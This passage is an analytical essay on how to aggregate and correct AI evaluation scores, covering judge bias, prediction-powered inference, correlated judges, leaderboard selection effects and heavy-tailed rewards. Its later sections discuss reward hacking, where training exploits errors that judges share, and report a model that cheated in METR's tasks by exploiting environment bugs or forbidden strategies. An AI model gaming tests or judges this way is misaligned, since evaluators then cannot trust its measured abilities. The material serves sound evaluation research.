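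The number of tasks may also be a poor measure of the effort involved. A developer who obtains the questions for one MMLU subject can usually obtain all 57, because they are in the same public dataset. Training on 45 subjects might be barely harder than training on 16. The mean win rate offers more protection when different organisations hold the tasks or some of the questions are secret.

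## Skewed, biased and correlated scores

If errors are independent, symmetric around the true value and not too heavy-tailed, the choice of loss has a modest effect. The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the Huber estimate all approach the true value as the number of scores grows, and differ only in how fast. They approach different values if the scores are skewed, and the same wrong value if the scorers share a bias.

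### When the mean and the median have different targets

Suppose an agent scores 100 in 40% of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its mean score is 40, so a company can expect 100 runs to earn about 4,000 points in total. Its median score is 0, which is what a typical run earns. If the success rate rose to 49%, the mean would rise by 9 points and the median would stay at 0. At 51%, the median would jump to 100.

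Other users need different numbers. Someone who can recognise a success and has time for five attempts will succeed at least once 92% of the time, while someone who needs five successes in a row will get them 1% of the time.

Compromises between the mean and the median are harder to interpret here. The interquartile mean is 30, and the Huber estimate is 33 with a threshold of 50 points and 6.7 with a threshold of 10. Few users would have a reason to want 6.7. More runs would make these estimates more precise without moving them towards the mean of 40 or the median of 0.

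The median is also unstable in small samples. The median of five runs is 100 about 32% of the time, and a team that reports it would then describe this agent as perfect.

Laplace noise is symmetric, so the mean and the median estimate the same value, and the median is better because it is more precise. When scores are skewed, the two generally estimate different values, so an evaluator has to decide which value to estimate before choosing a loss. The median's precision under Laplace noise is therefore not a reason to use it for skewed scores.

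The same applies when people disagree because an answer has more than one defensible rating. Suppose 60 people rate a blunt reply 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and 40 people rate it 9, because they want different things. The mean is 4.8 and the median is 2. The mean is appropriate if each rating measures how much that person benefits, and the median is appropriate if the developer wants to follow the majority. Neither estimates a hidden true rating. Adding a thousand raters would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Readers would learn more from seeing the split than from either the mean or the median.

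Such items can make up much of a dataset. Kohli tested his nine judges on pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled, and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli acknowledges that for the most disputed pairs, the majority label may be a common preference rather than the correct answer. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "entailment", a judge that answers "entailment" counts as wrong.

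### Errors that all scorers share

If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the five scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0 become 7, 8, 8, 9 and 1. The mean rises from 5.6 to 6.6 and the median from 7 to 8. The estimate also rises by one point under any other loss that depends only on the gap between the score and the estimate, because adding one point to every score and to the estimate leaves all the gaps unchanged. The geometric median shifts in the same way.

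Converting scores to ranks removes a bias that raises every system's scores equally, but not one that favours some systems over others, such as a preference for long answers.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are unbiased. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judge models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. Each group's average scores were highly reliable on all three. But the two groups agreed less with each other. Their agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on the scale from 0 to 10.

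The few graded examples that developers often include in a judge's instructions can also bias its scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that were mostly accepted answers made a judge accept far more answers than people did. This raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. Examples skewed equally towards rejection did not have the opposite effect. Giving every judge on a panel the same examples could therefore inflate all their scores at once. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over several random selections of them, but even a judge with balanced examples remained unreliable on individual answers.

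### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

Evaluators need scores from outside the panel to measure a bias that its members share. They usually ask people to score a small random sample of answers and treat those scores as correct.

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and people check 100 of them. The people accept 60 of the 100 and the judge accepts 72, because it wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects 4. The judge accepts 70% of the 900 unchecked answers.

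Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's bias from the checked answers and subtracts it:

0.70 − (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.58

The estimate is unbiased if people check a random sample, because the judge then has the same bias on average in both groups. Its variance has two parts:

(variance of the judge's verdicts)/900 + (variance of the gap between judge and people)/100

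The first part is 0.0002 and the second is 0.0019, so the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the judge's 900 other verdicts improve the precision only slightly.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and relies on the judge only in part:

0.60 + λ × (0.70 − 0.72)

The difference in brackets is zero on average, because each number is the judge's acceptance rate on a random sample. Any fixed λ therefore gives an unbiased estimate. At λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the judge's verdicts, and at λ = 1 it is the same as PPI. The λ with the lowest variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Here it is 0.57, which gives an estimate of 58.9%.

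The older Rogan–Gladen method comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts (56 of 60, or 0.93), and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects (24 of 40, or 0.60):

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.93 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.56

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so dividing by it greatly magnifies errors when the judge is poor.

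| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | 1.5 |
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 4.9 |
| PPI | 58.0% | 4.6 |
| PPI++ | 58.9% | 4.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 56.3% | about 7.5 |

The judge's scores alone give the smallest standard error, but their estimate is probably about ten points too high. People would have to check 144 answers to match the precision of PPI++ without a judge, so the judge's 900 verdicts replaced about 44 human labels.

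*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that every additional answer the judge scores reduces the variance without adding bias. But the reduction soon becomes tiny. In this example, an unlimited number of verdicts would lower the standard error only from 4.1 to 4.0 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half.

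An evaluator can correct a bias without using squared error, because the same approach works for medians and for other targets that minimise a convex loss.

### When correction costs more than it gains

The mean squared error of the judge's own acceptance rate is its squared bias plus the variance of its verdicts. PPI replaces the squared bias with the variance of the gap between judge and people, divided by the number of checked answers. If judge and people disagree on 20% of answers and people check 100, PPI lowers the mean squared error only if the bias is larger than about 4.4 points. With 15 checked answers, that threshold rises to about 11.2 points. Evaluators rarely know the bias in advance, and a small sample can't measure it well.

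Correction can also do worse than ignoring the judge. For plain PPI, this happens when the judge's scores and the human labels have the same variance and a correlation below 0.5. Early work on PPI++ claimed that it always improves on the labels alone, but this is only guaranteed for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones, where PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same few labels. For normally distributed data and unlimited judge scores, PPI++ beats n labels alone only if the correlation between judge and people is above

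1/√(n − 2)

The threshold correlation is 0.28 for 15 labels and 0.14 for 50. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.58 with the human labels, well above the threshold for 100 labels. Mani and colleagues also show that choosing λ on the same labels used for the estimate biases the result and can make its confidence intervals too narrow. Choosing λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half avoids the bias but raises the threshold for 50 labels to 0.21.

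*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that requires at least 15 human labels before it reports statistics on a judge's scores. In simulations with no real difference, nine tests with PPI corrections kept false positives at the intended rate, while the same kinds of test on uncorrected scores detected differences that did not exist.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used 414 to 494 votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. In each of 1,000 random splits, they kept 10% of the human votes as trusted labels and calculated a 90% confidence interval for Claude's win rate.

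| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and rival | not compared |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | slightly more than 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |

The judge's uncorrected win rate was accurate only where its errors happened to cancel. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen interval always contained the true rate but covered most of the scale.

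The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, a standard 90% interval for that estimate would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges may not have improved on it at all. In the match against Qwen3-235B, both judges had a correlation of only about 0.14 with people's votes, roughly the threshold that Mani and colleagues' formula gives for 49 labels. The experiment is good evidence against trusting an uncorrected judge, but weak evidence that a corrected one saves human labour.

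### One correction for two models

The Rogan–Gladen method is attractive in practice because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so a team might measure them once and reuse them for every model. PPI needs new human labels for each model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this shortcut can fail. If two models share the same correction, the difference between their corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J, so any bias in the raw difference grows by a factor of 1/J.

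He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. The judge's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49), which is 12.7 divided by 0.38.

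PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value. On mathematics questions, where Gemma led by 0.3 points, all three methods put it behind: the uncorrected judge by 4.6 points, the shared correction by 8.9 and PPI++ by 0.9. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

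### The effective number of scorers

Trusted labels can correct a system's average score, but not the judges' errors on individual answers. If those errors are correlated, adding judges helps much less than it seems to.

Suppose each judge's error on an answer is s + e, where s is the same for all judges and e is independent across judges. The sign of s may differ from one answer to the next. For any single answer, s acts like a shared bias, so it shifts the mean, the median and the geometric median by exactly s.

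Let σ² be the variance of each judge's error and γ the correlation between any two judges' errors. Then s has variance γσ², and e has variance (1 − γ)σ². Averaging N judges divides only the second variance by N:

variance of the mean = γσ² + (1 − γ)σ²/N = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)γ)/N

The mean of M independent judges would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the effective number of scorers:

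M = N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

As N grows, the variance approaches γσ², so the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.5, a million judges reduce the variance no more than two independent judges would.

Acharya and colleagues found that the scores of their open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. According to the formula, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.49 and 1.2 at 0.71. A hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.0 and 1.4, respectively.

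These figures may be too pessimistic, because the formula takes correlations between errors and the correlations used here are between scores. Judges' scores also rise and fall together because some answers are better than others. If true quality varies as much as each judge's error, the scores of three judges with independent errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, but the three still count as three independent judges.

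Acharya and colleagues also measured whether judges tended to come within a set distance of the reference score on the same answers. This is closer to the quantity in the formula, and the correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 again make three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones. This measure is also imperfect, because an incorrect reference score would make all the judges seem wrong at once.

Three other studies measured correlations between judges' errors directly:

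| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The last row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops.

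Ambiguous items explain some of this correlation. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The draws for each item were independent, so the shortfall arose because more people departed from the majority on some items than on others. But his nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 votes on the same datasets, and to 2.7 even on the 179 pairs where people largely agreed.

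Ignoring correlation makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether their ten open judges significantly favoured the better responses. They found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

More sophisticated aggregation can't recover much of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's result to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap.

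Choosing different judges may help more, but the studies disagree about which differences matter. In *SynthAVE*, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. Kohli found only a small difference between families, and his most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

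Hossain and colleagues found a clearer effect from mixing strong and weak judges, because the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The formula assumes that all judges have the same error variance, so it can overstate the value of adding weak ones. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

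### When scorers know different things

The mean, median and trimmed mean of a set of scores always lie between the lowest and highest scores. This is sensible when the scorers have the same evidence and differ only by noise. When they have different evidence, the best estimate may lie outside that range.

Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of a patient who has a scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Another sees only the blood test and also says 0.9. Both tests are reassuring, so someone who saw both results would be more than 90% sure, but any average of the two probabilities is still 0.9.

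If the two tests provide independent evidence, how far the combined probability rises above 90% depends on the probability before the tests. If half of all such patients are healthy, each test raises the odds of being healthy from 1:1 to 9:1, so both together raise them to 81:1, a probability of 98.8%. If 80% are healthy, the odds start at 4:1 and each test multiplies them by only 2.25, so the combined probability is 95.3%.

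The problem is general for calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she predicts, so that events she gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. An aggregate is efficient if it uses all the information in the forecasts. Satopää proves that an aggregate of calibrated forecasts is never efficient in practice if it lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever they differ.

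The reason is easiest to see when forecasts can take only a few values. Let 0.9 be the highest value that any forecaster gives. The event happens in 90% of the cases where the first forecaster says 0.9, so an efficient aggregate must average 0.9 over those cases. An aggregate that lies between the forecasts can't exceed 0.9, and it is lower whenever someone else gives a lower number. Its average can therefore be 0.9 only if all the forecasters say 0.9 in the same cases. The same argument applies to each lower value in turn. The aggregate is therefore efficient only if the forecasters always agree, which makes combining their forecasts unnecessary.

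Satopää extends the result to forecasts with random errors that average zero. Under mild conditions, similar aggregates remain inefficient even with very many forecasters.

The theorem matters for AI evaluation when scorers examine different evidence about the same fact. One might run a program's tests, another might read its code, and each might give a calibrated probability that the program works. If both probabilities are 0.9, the combined probability should usually be higher.

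It matters much less for a typical panel of judges, who read the same answer with the same instructions. They have little private evidence to combine, and averaging mainly reduces their noise. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to grades, because a grade isn't a probability that some event will happen. Two grades of 8 out of 10, for example, don't justify reporting a 9. The theorem doesn't apply to ratings that express different preferences either, because there is no single fact to predict.

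Treating correlated judges as independent can be a serious mistake. Kohli's nine judges were each right about 68% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. The 319 unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. With enough trusted labels, a developer can measure how often answers are right for each pattern of scores and report that frequency, even if it falls outside the range of the scores.

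## Scores under selection and strategic pressure

A frequency measured on past scores stays accurate only while new scores are produced in the same way. How scores are produced can change once someone gains from moving the aggregate. A scorer may exaggerate, or a developer may test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Training against the scores has a similar effect, because it favours whatever scores well, including answers that the scorers overrate.

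### A scorer who exaggerates

Suppose four judges give an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a fifth believes it deserves 9 and wants the aggregate to be as close to 9 as possible. Reporting 10 instead of 9 raises the mean from 7.4 to 7.6 but leaves the median at 7. A judge whose view is above the median can change the median only by reporting a score below it, which never moves the median closer to her view, so she has no reason to misreport.

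The other judges have the same incentive under the mean. If all five act on it, the judges who believe 8 and 9 both report 10, the one who believes 6 reports 0, and the two who believe 7 each report 7.5 to keep the mean at 7. None of them can then gain by changing only their own score. The mean now equals the median of their real views, but the scores are useless for anything else, such as estimating the noise.

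A rule is strategy-proof if no scorer can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which rules have this property, under these conditions:

- Each scorer has one favourite value for the aggregate and likes the result less the further it moves from that value on either side.
- The rule uses only the favourite values that scorers report, and it treats all scorers alike.
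- The rule never picks a value when another would suit some scorers better and none worse.

For n scorers, the strategy-proof rules are then exactly those that add n − 1 fixed numbers to the reported values and take the median of them all. With five judges and a scale from 0 to 10, adding two 0s and two 10s gives the ordinary median. Four 0s give the lowest score, and three 0s and one 10 give the second lowest. The cautious quantiles that minimise a tilted absolute loss are therefore strategy-proof too.

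A judge can still shift the result by exaggerating when the highest and lowest scores are discarded. With honest scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the trimmed mean is 7.33. If the judge who believes 8 reports 10, the rule drops the 10 instead of the 9, and the trimmed mean rises to 7.67.

Moulin's theorem offers limited protection, because the aggregate a scorer wants can differ from her opinion of the answer. A scorer with a stake in the answer's success may want a 10 whatever its quality. The median limits her influence to one vote, but if she controls three of the five, she can set the result. The theorem also applies only to values on a single line, so it doesn't extend to votes that rank three or more systems.

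If judges score several attributes and each wants the result as close as possible to her own scores, taking the median of each attribute separately is still strategy-proof, but taking the geometric median is not. Suppose two judges give (1, 5) and (9, 5), and a third believes the scores should be (9, 9). If she reports (9, 9), the geometric median is (7.98, 6.22), which is 2.96 points from her view. If she reports (8.2, 9) instead, the result is (7.49, 6.58), which is only 2.85 points away. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that the relative gain from misreporting has no general limit. With many judges there is a limit, which is small when the other judges' scores spread out evenly in all directions.

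### The best of many noisy scores

An aggregate can mislead even when every scorer is honest. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score is unbiased with standard normal noise. The highest score is above the true quality by 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the most favorable noise. With a hundred versions, the average excess is 2.51.

This bias is proportional to the standard error of the aggregate. If each version's score is the mean of five judges whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten versions overstates quality by about 1.4 points. Under normal noise, the median of five judges is less precise than the mean, so it would overstate quality by about 1.6 points. Both aggregates are unbiased for a version chosen in advance but become biased when the developer chooses the version by its score.

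The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average of all the versions. If true quality has variance a across versions, the noise has variance b, and both are normal and independent, the best estimate for a version that scores m points above average is

a/(a + b) × m

above average. Suppose a and b are both 1. The best of a hundred versions then scores 3.55 points above average, and its true quality is on average half that, or 1.77. The formula doesn't depend on the number of versions, because it already gives the average quality of all versions with that score.

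When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the ranking. Suppose the versions' true qualities have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. One version scores 9 in a single run with a noise variance of 4, and another averages 8.5 over sixteen such runs. Their shrunken scores are 5.8 and 7.8.

The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. When the two have covariance c, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) replaces the factor with (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for scores above a high threshold. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the factor falls slightly, from 0.67 to 0.63.

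Heavy-tailed noise does much more damage. The table gives the best estimate of quality when quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise is either normal with the same standard deviation or Cauchy with a width of 1.

| Score, above average | Estimated quality, normal noise | Estimated quality, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

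Under Cauchy noise, a score of 10 is almost certainly an error, so it is weaker evidence of quality than a score of 2. No fixed shrinkage factor can account for this. To correct for it, an evaluator would have to know how heavy the tails are, and can't learn that from a handful of scores.

A larger search makes the problem worse. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails by a number θ, which is 2 for normal noise and below 1 for heavy-tailed noise. The paper proves that the expected largest of n errors grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and that it grows this fast for some distributions. At that rate, squaring a very large n doubles log n and so multiplies the expected largest error by about 1.4 when θ is 2, but by 4 when θ is 0.5.

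The choice of loss matters a great deal when scores are used to pick a winner. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, about one score in 300 is too high by more than 100 times the distribution's width, and the mean of five scores is that far too high just as often. The median of five is that far too high only if at least three of the scores are, which happens about once in three million cases if the errors are independent. Taking medians before picking a winner therefore removes most of the extreme errors that would otherwise determine the result.

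A simpler remedy is to score the winner again and report only the new scores. If the noise averages zero, the mean of the new scores is unbiased however many versions the developer tried, although heavy-tailed noise can still make it imprecise.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a public dispute arose over selection on Chatbot Arena, which turns its visitors' votes into Bradley–Terry scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes on 243 models. They found that some developers could test several variants of a model under false names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of the year. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants made one model public,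 which took second place.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed how much this matters. The company said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the selection bias fades as new votes arrive after release. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

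LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. Their 95% intervals extend about 20 points either way, so each score has a standard error of about 10. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's lower figure of 11 points for 50 such variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. A bias of either size could move a model past several close rivals.

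Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are less reliable. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. A spread that large would also come mostly from real differences between variants, so picking the highest score would mostly find a better model.

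But "better" here means better at winning votes on Arena. If a developer picks the variant that suits Arena's voters, it will keep its lead when the same people vote again, even if it is no better elsewhere. New votes remove only the part of the lead that came from noise. Singh and colleagues mainly proposed publishing every variant's score permanently, so that readers could see how many versions competed. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

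A developer can pick the best of 27 means, medians or win rates as easily as the best of 27 Bradley–Terry scores, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss would not settle the dispute.

### Heavy-tailed errors in training

Training a language model against a reward model is like picking the best of an enormous number of responses. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its original version, where the reward model is presumably more accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed rewards can defeat this penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

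They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a modified model gets a reward of t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by about 10 whatever t is, but the KL divergence falls from about 0.08 at t = 1,000 to about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. If the original rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

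If quality is light-tailed, nearly all the added reward in such a model is error, and average quality stays close to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern for selection. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of responses above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, so a very high score doesn't indicate better than average quality. Average quality keeps rising if the errors are independent and have light enough tails, provided quality has no upper limit.

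The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also tested two reward models for heavy tails. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. These results cover only models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

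The theorem, like the warning about Cauchy noise, applies mainly to unbounded scores, such as the raw outputs of reward models, but a judge using a bounded scale can still give a bad answer the top score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi later allowed the error to depend on quality. In their normal case, the correlation between score and quality vanishes among the top scores, but quality keeps rising. They also constructed a case where large errors go with low quality, so the average quality of the top responses falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides quality by 4 for one tail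 shape and by 16 for a lighter one. The link between error and quality can therefore matter as much as heavy tails.

As a second change, Zhang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which grows faster when a response becomes much more probable than it was. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays near 4.6 as t grows instead of vanishing. They prove that, for the tails they study, limiting this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

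Researchers tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards by training a language model of 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measuring quality with a stronger one. Because ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, measured quality first rose and then collapsed. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the reward and measured quality tracked each other more closely. The experiment shows how the mechanism works but does not measure how often it occurs. Raising rewards to a power while keeping their signs leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it would not have affected a method that used only ranks.

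According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad response can stall training even if its reward is above average rather than extreme, because the model settles near it for a time instead of moving on to better responses. Pessimistic aggregates offer another defence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained to be pessimistic needed no KL penalty.

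### How far a search can exploit an ensemble

The theorems about tails treat the reward as a single number. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August 2026, Afrin and Shihab study the case where that number is the mean of several judges' scores and a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses.

Each judge's error can be split into a shared part and an individual part, as in the derivation of the effective number of scorers. Disagreement among the judges measures only the individual parts, so a panel can disagree a lot while its mean is accurate. It can also agree closely on a response that all its members overrate. If every judge gives a response an 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3.

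Their guarantees require judges on a common scale and errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If v bounds the variance of the mean's error in this sense, the response with the highest mean score overstates its own quality by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any offset that applies equally to all responses to the same prompt. Its quality falls short of the best available response by at most twice that amount. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With 32 responses, the limit on the overstatement is 2.63 points for one judge, 2.04 for five and 1.86 for an unlimited number. More judges can't bring it any lower, because the search still exploits the shared error.

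The guarantees also hold when each new response depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and equally light-tailed after every step. Training a language model on the scores moves it towards responses that the judges overrate, so this condition may fail. Afrin and Shihab say that their result doesn't cover such cases.

In simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its guaranteed limit and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its own, so the second limit is very loose.

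A later experiment compared six aggregation rules on real data. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and up to five judge models scored them. On 120 problems held back for testing, no rule chose correct answers significantly more often than the plain mean. The rule that weighted judges by the covariance of their errors got one more problem right than the mean, and the best individual judge got three fewer. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

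Using several judges made a clearer difference. Five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). They also overstated the quality of their choices less.

Measuring the shared error requires outside evidence, which can also be noisy. If researchers treat a stronger judge's scores as the truth, its mistakes look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that two reference judges with independent errors would solve this problem, but real judges' errors may not be independent. Their two reference judges had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normal-like tails. When calibrated on 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was too loose to be useful in any of 855 settings, and they estimate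 that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also raise its own score during a test. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same agent software. The estimated 50% horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

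| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions.

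Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model completes within the rules, but may understate its ability if it could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting it as success measures how long a task the model can pass by any means, including cheating. Dropping the runs with cheating avoids skewing the estimate only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved honestly. If it cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail, dropping those runs removes failures and overstates the time horizon. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

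When METR tried reasonable alternatives to its curve and loss function, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changed by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the runs in which the model cheated, rather than counting them as failures, raises the horizon by a factor of 6, and counting them as successes raises it by a factor of at least 24. The exact ratios mean little, because the comparison involves two different models and the higher estimates lie far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably. But an evaluator has to decide what counts as a success before fitting any curve, whether the loss is squared error or logarithmic.
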